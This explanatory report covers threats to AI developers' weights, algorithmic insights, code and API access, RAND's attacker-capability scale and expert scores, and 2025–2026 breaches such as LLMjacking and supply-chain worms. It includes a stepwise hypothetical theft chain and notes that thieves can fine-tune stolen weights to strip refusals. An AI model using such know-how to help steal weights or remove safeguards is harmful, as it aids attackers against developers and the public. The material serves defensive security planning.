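# Who might steal from an AI developer: criminals, insiders, rivals and states in security planning

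## What an AI developer has to protect

An AI developer is a company that trains advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google or OpenAI. Training means running huge amounts of text, images or other data through a program on thousands of specialised chips and adjusting the program's internal numbers until it gives useful answers. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of what that money buys is information, which a thief can copy without removing the original, so the owner may never notice the theft.

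Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters data without permission) and availability (systems keep running). *AI Integrity*, by the think tank IAPS, applies this division to AI. Theft breaches confidentiality, while sabotage, such as secretly changing a model so that it misbehaves, breaches integrity and needs different defences.

### What there is to steal

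The model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, calls them an AI developer's "crown jewels" because they condense everything that went into training, including computing that reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival needs chips, data and know-how to rebuild such a model, but a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which is the structural plan of the model before training, and computing power to run it. The thief might work out the architecture from the weights file itself, and RAND put the cost of running the model in 2024 at less than half a US cent for about 750 words.

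Open-weight models show that outsiders can run and modify a model without its training code or data. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, but most keep back the code and data. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, describes the marginal cost to a competitor who offers a stolen model to customers as "negligible". That is fair compared with the cost of training, though the competitor still has to pay for chips and electricity.

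Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train and run. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the work on weights, the term covers new model designs, methods of cleaning data, ways of improving a model after its main training, and tricks that let a finished model answer faster. The paper cites an estimate that better technique alone halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a company one year behind in technique needs nearly three times the computing power for the same result, which gives some idea of how much computing power a year's worth of stolen insights could save.

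Source code is the human-readable form of a program's instructions. An AI developer's code covers the systems that prepare data, train models and serve them to customers. It overlaps heavily with the insights because it implements many of them, so a thief gets working versions of many techniques. The thief can also study the code at leisure for flaws to use in a later attack.

Training data is a less obvious target. Developers often scrape it from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers, as RAND pointed out, so a rival can obtain much of the raw material legally. A thief gains the work that the developer added, such as choosing, filtering and deduplicating the material, or writing new examples for the model to learn from.

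A developer also has to protect access to the running model, which every customer has in a limited form. A criminal with a stolen account can use the model for free, subject to any safeguards and monitoring the developer applies. A rival can collect the model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them in breach of the provider's terms, which is known as unauthorised distillation. This lets the rival acquire capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost", according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

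### Weights compared with insights

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and their size makes them easier to protect. Smuggling out one terabyte at ten megabits a second, which may be slow enough to escape attention in a large company, takes about nine days. Few people need to read the whole file, since staff and customers mostly need the model's answers. A developer can therefore keep the weights on servers, ban them from laptops, and give everyone else access to the model through an interface that does not allow the weights to be copied.

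Keeping a model on a few well-guarded servers is realistic during development, but much less so once the model is a popular product. Customers expect it to be online at all hours, and *CloakLM* describes how companies serve their models from rented chips and shared data centres in many locations, with the same weights unchanged through millions of requests.

An insight is much smaller. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list properties that determine how hard one is to protect: its size and complexity, how many people need it for their work, where it is held, and whether outsiders can detect it from the way the product behaves. Two more determine its value to a thief: how well it transfers to other models, and its shelf life, meaning how long it stays useful before somebody else discovers or surpasses it.

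Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that helped turn raw language models into usable assistants, shows how these properties combine. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. An engineer could explain the method in a short conversation, though the details that make it work reliably would take longer. Researchers and the engineers who build the system need to know it, and the people who compare answers need to know part of it. It is also recorded in code, slides and written instructions. Customers would notice that the model had become better at following instructions, but they might not be able to tell why.

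Its core method is no longer secret, because researchers published it in 2017. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that an adversary who had obtained it earlier would have had no model to run but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. They rate some insights as strategically more valuable than any single set of weights, because an insight can improve successive models while a weight file provides only one.

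A stolen training recipe does little for a group without the chips, data and engineers to follow it, although the group can still sell it to somebody who has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the Chinese developer DeepSeek to illustrate how better technique can make up for less hardware. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests, although by public accounts they were trained with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. As they note, DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and outside analysts estimated its spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Few thieves could therefore imitate even DeepSeek, the standard example of doing more with less.

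Large, complicated insights are hard to steal, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong sign that these are the most valuable ones. The attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer design behind most current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A thief who studies stolen weights can also recover some of the techniques that produced them, so protecting insights requires securing the weights as well as the insights themselves.

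### How a theft works

Suppose a group wants the weights of a developer's newest model. One member poses as a recruiter and sends an engineer a job description. When the engineer opens the file, it exploits a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know of or has not fixed, so the attack works even on a fully updated laptop. The intruders search the laptop and find a password in an old notes file. The password lets them into an internal system with overly loose permissions, and from there they reach a test server that holds a forgotten second copy of the weights. Over the next few weeks they exfiltrate the copy, meaning they move it out of the developer's systems to a machine of their own, in pieces small enough to pass for ordinary traffic.

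An attack vector is a way of getting closer to the protected asset. This theft chained five of them: the false recruiter, the zero-day, the exposed password, the loose permissions and the spare copy. All five are among the 38 vectors that RAND catalogued for weights, and attackers have already used most of the 38 against other targets. The defender also has several chances to break such a chain. If somebody had deleted the spare copy, the intruders would have needed another route to the weights and would have risked discovery while they looked for it.

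The attack surface is every point where an attacker could try to get in. Here it includes the engineer's inbox, the laptop, the internal system and the test server, along with all others like them in the company. The attack surface for insights is wider, because a group that wanted one might have needed only a slide deck from the laptop, or might never have touched a computer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, including six specific to this kind of asset, such as drawing an employee out in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder or learning from a former member of staff. The 20 experts they consulted were most concerned about human intelligence, which means getting secrets through people. Their ranking is based on judgement, not a count of incidents, but it is consistent with the fact that people carry insights in their heads.

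Which of these points to defend, and how strongly, depends on the threat model, which is a stated view of who may attack, what they want, what they can do and which of them the defence must stop. A developer that worries only about opportunists with stolen passwords will ask staff for a second proof of identity at login. That might have stopped the imagined group at the internal system, but it would not have stopped the zero-day. A developer that expects attackers with zero-days has to assume that some laptops will be compromised and keep the weights where those laptops cannot reach them. To make threat models comparable, RAND grades attacking operations on a five-step scale of operational capacity, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state's top-priority operation with up to $1 billion.

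### Why the loss can reach beyond the company

While a model runs on the developer's own systems, the developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and correct a flaw for every user at once. Someone who steals the weights can escape these controls by running the model on computers the developer cannot monitor and training it further on harmful examples to remove the refusals. Researchers have shown that this kind of training works on open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief has no reputation or legal standing to lose, and so lacks some of the reasons companies have to be cautious.

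No one can recall model weights once they have leaked. When weights are public, hosting sites can take down the copies they know of, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved the file can post it again elsewhere. A thief who keeps the weights private is even harder to deal with, because there is no public copy to take down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models in circulation among its research priorities, on the grounds that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public.

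The evidence for all this comes from models that developers released or that leaked. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cited press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights.

A stolen model cannot be recalled, but it may lose its value over time. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and technique improve. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Much of the harm from a theft therefore comes from dangerous capabilities reaching the wrong people months early, before others have prepared.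 Those months could matter a great deal if the model is good at finding software flaws. The harm would fall mostly on people outside the company, which is one reason why Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, want public money for protections that a company cannot justify commercially (some of them work for a firm that sells security services to AI developers).

### Who might do it

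Criminal groups take whatever they can sell or use for extortion. Insiders are people with authorised access, such as employees and contractors, who take or leak protected assets or help others get them. Their access already puts them past many of the defences. Rival companies want to catch up without paying for the research. States want models and know-how for economic, military or intelligence purposes. Their intelligence services can spend years on one target and combine hacking with recruited agents and physical break-ins. A single theft may involve more than one of these groups, as when a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee or a criminal group sells what it stole to a company that can use it.

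## Ranking attackers by resources and access

A planner cannot tell how strong a defence has to be just by knowing whether the attacker is a criminal, an insider, a rival company or a state. A criminal may be a teenager with a stolen password or a member of a syndicate that employs its own programmers. A state may send a routine phishing email (a message that tricks the reader into giving up a password) or spend years on one target. RAND therefore ranks attacking operations by the people, time and money that go into them, and by the tools and access that the attackers already have.

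| Step | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Tools and access at the start | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security experience | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2 | One capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking tools, no access to the target | Lone professional hackers; hacker groups on low-priority targets |
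| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access to the target | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups |
| OC3 (insider) | An employee, such as a senior researcher | Not specified | Far less than a syndicate has | Significant access to sensitive resources | Disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and the interception of communications | Many state-backed hacker groups and intelligence agencies |
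| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

RAND names each step, such as "amateur attempts" for OC1, but treats the names as examples and the descriptions as the definition. Each step includes everything attackers on the lower steps can do. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5.

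The scale grades operations, so one attacker can appear at several levels. RAND puts an experienced hacker who attacks systems at random at OC1, and a strong hacker group at OC2 when it spends little effort on a target. It estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. That seems plausible given a press report, which RAND cites, that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, although the count doesn't measure how large each one was. A developer that fears a foreign state therefore still has to judge how high a priority it is for that state.

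### How RAND scored the attackers

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts about what attackers at each level can do. Fourteen worked for leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six came from government, six from the wider security industry, and four were independent AI experts who had once worked for leading developers. Only two specialised in insiders, though the report treats insiders as one of the most serious threats.

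RAND drew its 38 attack vectors from these interviews and from published sources, and sorted them into nine categories. Attackers can run their own code on the victim's machines, abuse existing passwords, break the system that controls access, or bypass it. They can also exploit weaknesses specific to AI, tap private networks, enter buildings, tamper with suppliers' products, and recruit or pressure people. RAND included vectors with evidence of a real attack. It also included a few state methods because several experts said they knew of secret cases, and some AI-specific methods because most of the experts who commented thought them likely.

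For each vector, the experts estimated how likely a single operation by attackers at each rank was to succeed against a single target. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with only the basic protections of SL1, the lowest of RAND's five security levels. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The estimate also accounts for the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the cost and the risk.

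The experts gave initial estimates, commented on RAND's draft scores and discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on the scores they thought were wrong. Some offered ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than averages. RAND also overruled experts who called an attack infeasible when attackers of that kind had already carried it out. The scores are good enough to compare attackers, but they are not measured success rates.

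Nine of the 38 rows give a sense of how differently the vectors respond to resources:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using a known flaw that the victim has not patched | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a misconfigured system | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Finding a less secure spare copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
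| Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Having zero-days in large numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Almost anybody can trick staff, and a lone professional at OC2 succeeds more often than not. An attack using a single zero-day becomes likely to succeed at OC3, while large stocks of zero-days are mostly limited to states. Extra resources barely improve an attacker's chances of exploiting a misconfigured system, probably because a bigger budget only helps the attacker look for mistakes the victim has already made.

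The number of vectors scoring 4 or 5 gives a rough measure of each level's reach. No vector scores that high at OC1, and only two do at OC2 (tricking staff and using unpatched flaws). The count rises to 13 at OC3, 18 at OC4 and 29 at OC5. The two biggest increases, of 11 vectors each, come where the budget grows a hundredfold. By this measure, a company that has worried only about lone hackers faces a bigger change if an organised group targets it than if a routine state operation later replaces that group.

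RAND counts eight vectors that are "likely infeasible" up to OC3 and feasible above it. Two work through people or institutions. Attackers get a trained agent hired, or they gain a financial or legal hold over the company, perhaps through an investment, and use it to force access. Three are physical attacks, in which they slip past a building's controls, break into protected hardware, or stage an armed break-in. The other three are technical. Attackers can plant a hidden weakness in a security product, read secrets from the signals a machine gives off, or reconstruct weights from a model's answers. (A ninth vector, military takeover, stays at 1 until OC5.) A developer that plans only for criminals has little reason to spend money on these eight, and RAND suspects that many companies have not considered them.

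A theft usually takes several vectors, which widens the gap between attacker levels. One example is the chain of the false recruiter, the zero-day, the exposed password, the loose permissions and the spare copy. If each link has the middle probability for its score and the links are independent, the chain's chance of success is about 0.2% at OC1, 1% at OC2, 11% at OC3 and 33% at OC4. This is only an illustration, not a calculation RAND made. The figures are probably too low for the average company RAND had in mind, because a company that is careless in one place is often careless in others, and attackers who get stuck can try another route. The chances would be lower for a developer with better defences than the average company.

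The scores also date from 2024, and RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly, including social engineering and all five AI-specific attacks. Headcount is already a weaker guide to an operation's level, since *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent to run an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in a month. RAND's definitions can still cover such cases because they compare capability. An operation is OC3 if it is about as capable as ten professionals, however many people take part.

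### When attackers keep trying

Each score covers one operation, and a well-known developer should expect more than one. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the overall chance of a success, but doesn't calculate by how much. Suppose, for illustration, that one operation has a 5% chance of stealing the weights and that twenty groups try independently. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. To reduce that to 5%, the developer would have to cut each group's chance to about 0.26%.

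By the same arithmetic, if an attack with a score of 1 has a 20% chance of success, the top of that band, three independent attempts have a 49% chance of at least one success. "Likely infeasible" is therefore a fair label for a single attempt, but it could understate the risk from an attack that many people might try.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all twenty groups rely on the same flaw in the same product, and there is a 5% chance that the developer left it open, then either every group gets in or none does, and the overall chance of a break-in stays at 5%. Real attackers are only partly independent, because they read the same advice and buy the same tools but do not all use them the same way.

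The odds can also change from one attempt to the next. If the developer catches the third group and closes the hole it used, the other seventeen will find it harder to break in. But if nobody notices the third group, it may sell the passwords it found and make the fourth group's attempt easier. A planner can reasonably use the 64% to warn about large numbers of attempts, but should not present it as a forecast in a budget request.

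Security specialists often say that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while the defender has to succeed every time. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists this as one of the attacker's advantages, but it also lists the attacker's need to get through all the defences as one of the defender's. Both apply to a developer with several layers of protection, which has to stop all twenty groups but can stop each of them at any layer. In the example, a new layer that halved every group's chance of success, from 5% to 2.5%, would cut the chance that at least one succeeds from 64% to about 40%.

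This calculation requires an estimate of how many attempts to expect, which RAND's scale does not include. Attackers at the lower levels cost little to equip and are presumably numerous, while even the most capable states run only a handful of OC5 operations. A modest weakness that amateurs can find may therefore deserve attention before a serious one that only a state could use.

### Scores for algorithmic insights

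Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same five steps in 2026 but asked about stealing insights instead of weights. Ten of their 20 experts met at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely. Four of the experts had a background in security engineering and three in human intelligence attacks, but only one in AI research. The group judged 44 attack vectors, most of them carried over from the work on weights.

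Their scores are not equivalent to RAND's earlier ones, although both run from 1 to 5. Each expert gave a yes-or-no answer on whether a vector was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to the five-point scale. A high score therefore seems to reflect how many experts said yes, whereas the 2024 scores stood for a probability of success. Readers also cannot compare the two reports row by row, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer them to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers compartmentalisation, the practice of dividing secrets so that no one person or system holds them all.

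The experts found several vectors feasible even for the amateurs of OC1, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees, social engineering and tampering with shared software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this mainly to defenders' mistakes. Such mistakes are common, and an amateur needs more patience than skill to find them. The researchers cite an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes uploaded to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, contain unprotected passwords or other secrets, and a finding that in more than 11% of reported American data breaches the organisation had disclosed the data by accident.

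The two reports differ sharply on software from outside suppliers. RAND gave attacks through third-party code a 1 at OC1 in 2024, but in 2026 attacks on the software supply chain scored highly at every step. Most AI development relies on open-source components that many people can contribute to, so an attacker can plant harmful code in one and wait for a developer to install it. Tampering with hardware remained much harder for OC1 and OC2 because it takes physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer. The change in the software scores may reflect a real increase in danger, but the later study also used different experts, who answered a different question about a different asset.

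The ratings for human intelligence show a similar contrast. RAND gave all five of its human intelligence vectors, including bribery and extortion, a 1 at both OC1 and OC2. The 2026 participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every step. Much of the contrast comes from the type of asset, since a conversation can reveal an insight but not a weight file. Money and staff therefore give an attacker less of an advantage when the target is an insight, and a developer cannot assume that its best ideas are safe from attackers at the bottom of the scale.

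### Insiders and crime syndicates on one step

RAND ranked attackers on a single scale so that companies and policymakers could match more capable models with stronger security. It knew the scale would be crude, because it combines funding, expertise, numbers, access and infrastructure. The oddest result is OC3, which puts a syndicate with ten professionals and a million dollars in the same category as a disgruntled researcher who may have little money and no hacking experience.

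RAND puts insiders and criminal syndicates together in OC3 because a robust defence against either takes a comparable level of investment, even though the specific measures overlap only in part. Limiting access to the weights to very few people helps against both, because a dishonest employee is less likely to have access and a syndicate that takes over an employee's laptop is less likely to reach the weights from it. RAND's recommended defences for OC3 combine everything needed against every attacker in the category.

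This works for a developer that buys the whole package, but many will buy only part of it at first. A company could spend half of the money on keeping outsiders off its network and still have almost no protection against a senior researcher with valid access. It would be misleading for that company to call itself halfway to stopping OC3, because that describes only its spending. Planners should track progress for this step on two separate lists, one for syndicates and one for insiders.

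The OC3 scores have a related weakness, because each one describes whichever attacker on the step is best at that vector. The high score for zero-days presumably describes a hacker group, while the score for planting a device on the premises may better describe someone with a staff badge. Together, the scores describe an attacker with the strengths of both. Such an attacker can exist, for instance when a syndicate recruits an employee, but the column overstates what most individual attackers on this step could do.

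Every company has insiders from the day it hires its first employee, although the ranking also suggests that they become a concern only after a company has dealt with OC1 and OC2. RAND itself warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a company that has prepared only for attackers up to OC2.

### The top of the scale

The experts agreed much more closely about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They also agreed more about ordinary hacking than about physical entry, suppliers or human intelligence, where states have many of their advantages. They disagreed especially about large stocks of zero-days and about reading secrets from a machine's emissions. Most agreed that nobody could be sure about the AI-specific attacks. Some thought that defences designed for OC3 would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

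Secrecy explains some of this. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND concludes that anyone who relied only on detected cases would underestimate the attackers at the top of the ranking. That is a good reason for caution, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the experts' higher estimates.

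Commercial interest is another reason to read the top scores with some care. Dan Lahav, a co-author of the report, is chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, according to Irregular's web page on the study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Such a company stands to gain if developers prepare for stronger attackers. The scores may still be right, and people with enough experience to judge such attacks often work in the industry, but independent estimates of the upper steps would be valuable.

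Budgets are a poor guide to what a state can do. Planners often ask what an attack would cost and then who could afford it. RAND gives the example of an exploit that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. Buying or developing one would cost an estimated $500,000, half of the largest OC3 budget. But a state may already own such an exploit and can use it more than once. Over twenty operations, the cost would be $25,000 each. Zero-days, the undisclosed flaws behind such exploits, can last long enough for that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that an average of 6.9 years pass between an attacker's supplier finding one and somebody else making it public.

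The OC4 budget is misleading for the same reason. Ten million dollars spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which would barely pay experienced specialists in a rich country. That leaves nothing for infrastructure, legal cover and intercepted communications, which the attacker already has under the definition. A company that compares its own security budget with the $10 million will underestimate the attacker.

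However, every operation risks exposing the tool, and once the vendor fixes the flaw, the state loses it for other targets too. States therefore have a reason to save their best tools for the targets that matter most. This makes small developers somewhat less likely to face those tools but does little to protect leading ones.

RAND's scores for states mostly assume a foreign service that works in secret. A developer's own government may be able to enter its offices openly or order its staff to cooperate. RAND warns that where intelligence services use such powers at home, companies will find their weights much harder to protect than the scores imply.

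### Sorting attackers by motive

A planner can also sort attackers by what they want. RAND left motive out of its definitions, although motive affects what a thief takes and what happens afterwards. An extortionist has to tell the victim about the theft to collect a ransom. A foreign intelligence service usually gains most if the victim never finds out. Somebody who believes everyone should have the technology may publish the weights. All three could take the same file by the same route, but the developer would need a different response to each.

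Motive also matters among attackers at the same level of the scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention two American officials who became spies. A foreign service recruited Ana Montes because of her ideological views, while Robert Hanssen spied for money. A scale of resources and access would put them at the same level. Checks for debts or unexplained income might catch somebody like Hanssen but would probably miss somebody like Montes, and better pay would not change her mind.

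Ranking attackers mainly by capacity works better than ranking them by motive, because capacity is a better guide to how much protection to buy. A lone hacker and a syndicate may both want money, so motive gives little idea of how strong the defences must be. Victims also often learn the motive only after the theft, if at all, and a single operation can involve several, as when a state that wants military advantage pays an employee who wants to clear a debt. Motive is still useful for deciding which assets to watch and anticipating what an attack on them might look like.

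RAND's scores reflect some motive, because they cover willingness as well as ability. Armed break-in scores only 1 at OC3, a level that includes well-resourced terrorist groups. Such a group could probably get weapons more easily than a software company could stop an armed attack, so the low score may mean that the experts thought few attackers would accept the risk. A developer that has received credible threats from violent people should make its own estimate of the armed break-in scores.

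## Criminal groups, and what AI tools add to their reach

Most criminals who break into companies want money. At an AI developer they can get it by threatening to publish stolen files, reselling access to the models, exploiting customers' personal data or selling the company's code.

### How criminals earn from an AI developer

Gangs usually extort a company by copying its confidential files and threatening to post them on a leak site, a web page for the data of victims who refuse to pay. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025) describes how the Conti gang instructed its members to look for confidential documents, staff records and company projects to use as leverage. An AI developer has plenty of such material, including plans for unreleased models. A developer that pays has little assurance that its files will stay private, since the gang can keep a copy.

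Reselling access is a newer business. Customers' software sends an access key with each request to a model so that the provider knows whom to bill. A thief who has the key can sell requests to other people while the owner gets the bill. The security company Sysdig dates this practice, known as LLMjacking, to May 2024. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations, as Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. These sums are the victims' losses. The thieves presumably earn much less, because buyers of stolen access will expect a discount.

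The theft of customer data can hurt people who have never dealt with the AI company. In October 2026 criminals broke into Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models for other businesses. Uber then warned nearly 150,000 drivers that the thieves had their names, addresses, dates of birth and driving licence numbers, according to Inc. Russia. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the intruders also reached chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of the workspaces at Notion, a maker of office software. Such transcripts contain whatever users typed or pasted in, which may include their employer's secrets.

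Criminals have offered stolen code at cheap prices. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP offered about 450 code repositories (project folders with a program's source code and its history) from the French developer Mistral for $25,000 or less. The group claimed that they included code for training and running models, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The security company Sophos reported that in the same month the group listed about 3,800 internal repositories from GitHub, the code-sharing site, for upwards of $50,000. The price rose to $95,000 when another gang, Lapsus$, joined the sale, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Mistral price was at most about $56 a repository, and the higher GitHub price was about $25. These are asking prices, but they suggest that the sellers did not expect buyers to compete for the code.

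### What stolen weights would be worth to them

Large models need more computing power than most criminals own, but a well-funded group could rent it. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and each chip has 0.2 terabytes of memory. Ten chips would hold the weights, and sixteen would leave enough memory to run the model. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip per hour, sixteen chips would cost $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a full year. The group could therefore afford occasional use, but running the model all year would take more than half of the largest budget that RAND attributes to a crime syndicate.

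A criminal who just wants to use a leading model has easier options than stealing its weights, such as a stolen API key or a good open-weight model. But the developer can't monitor how a thief uses stolen weights, which would matter to a gang that wanted a leading model's help with hacking.

Stolen weights would be awkward to sell. A buyer has to run the model to check that it is genuine, and a company that offered it openly would risk being recognized and sued. The seller also cannot prove that no other copies exist, so a buyer has little reason to trust a promise of exclusivity. TeamPCP promised to sell Mistral's code to only one buyer, but four months later somebody, whether TeamPCP or not, was offering code that looked much like it, as Amir (2026) reported in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*.

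The most plausible buyers of stolen model weights are a state, which could run the model in secret, and the developer itself, which has a strong reason to pay because it could not undo a leak. Criminals are therefore more likely to use the weights for extortion than to run the model themselves.

Fireworks AI may already have lost model weights. Inc. Russia lists them among the data that the company said intruders had reached, and UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg, mentions partly built models. Since Fireworks serves open models, these were probably versions that customers had adapted. Their theft would be serious for those customers, but it would not give the thieves a leading developer's newest model.

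### From a stolen password to a demand

Criminal groups often break in with a valid password or access key. They may trick an employee into typing it on a fake sign-in page, buy it from another criminal, or collect it with malware on the employee's computer. If the target's defences are good, they can look for a supplier that holds the target's data or has a key to its systems. Once inside, they move from one system to the next, copy whatever looks valuable, and demand payment, sending a sample of the data to prove the theft.

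Several groups may share the work. According to Greig, Google's investigators found that some LLMjacking groups specialise in breaking in and then hand the access to others, who resell it. Researchers believe that TeamPCP, which plants malware in software that programmers install, began working in 2026 with Lapsus$, which is known for tricking people out of their passwords. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues hackers' methods, records that TeamPCP has also announced partnerships with ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays. Whoever finds a small weakness can therefore pass it on to a more serious gang.

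The breach at Mercor in spring 2026 followed much of this pattern. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. TeamPCP had planted malware in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services, to steal passwords and keys from computers that installed the library. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* that Mercor had confirmed the attack affected it. Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records, and published samples, but it was unclear how the gang had obtained them.

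Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The companies were concerned that the files might show how they train their models. A supplier that has never held model weights can still leak algorithmic insights, because it must know what data its customers want and how they want people to judge it.

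### Other intrusions at AI developers and suppliers

The hacking group Lapsus$ was attacking technology companies before the current AI boom. In March 2022 it published source code for Microsoft products, including the search engine Bing and the voice assistant Cortana. Microsoft confirmed that the group had taken over one account and said that no customer code or data was involved. In 2023 a London court found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's hacking.

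In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its AI technologies from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. According to *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (Insurance Journal, 2024), executives told staff that April but did not tell the public because no customer or partner information had been stolen. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The hacker's motive is unknown, and outsiders have little besides the company's own judgement to rely on, because OpenAI did not alert the FBI or other law enforcement (Fortune, 2024).

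In November 2025, an attacker copied OpenAI customer records from Mixpanel, a supplier that measured how people used OpenAI's website for programmers. The records included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats, passwords or access keys. These records are mainly useful for writing convincing fake emails to the customers.

In May 2026 TeamPCP released a worm, a program that spreads itself from victim to victim, through TanStack, a popular set of free software. The worm reached two OpenAI employees' devices and copied a limited number of passwords and keys from code repositories those employees could open, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates and asked Mac users to update their OpenAI apps. OpenAI found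 no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data or its intellectual property.

The same worm hit Mistral. Mistral (2026) traced its case to one developer's device and found that the attackers had published malicious versions of its software kit, which were available for about three hours. Anyone who installed one could be compromised too. The company told reporters that the stolen code was not part of its core repositories, which may help explain the low price.

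The two breaches at Fireworks in October 2026 led to further victims in a similar way. A well-known criminal group carried out the first, using the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. In the second, intruders broke into an outside cloud provider and moved from there to Fireworks' development machines. According to Inc. Russia, one of them obtained a key that Cursor, a maker of programming software, had given to Fireworks, and later used credentials from the exposed data to publish a malicious Cursor extension. Fireworks suspects that the attackers wanted to sell access to models, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*.

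### Defences that work against them

Strong sign-in requires something that a criminal cannot collect with a fake web page. A six-digit code sent by text message is better than a password alone, but an employee can be fooled into typing it on the wrong site. A physical security key prevents this because it responds only to the genuine site's address. The key does not protect the session token, a file that keeps a user signed in and that malware can copy. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes how Russian spies used a stolen session token to enter a European target's Microsoft 365 accounts. Companies should therefore also keep sessions short and tie them to a particular device.

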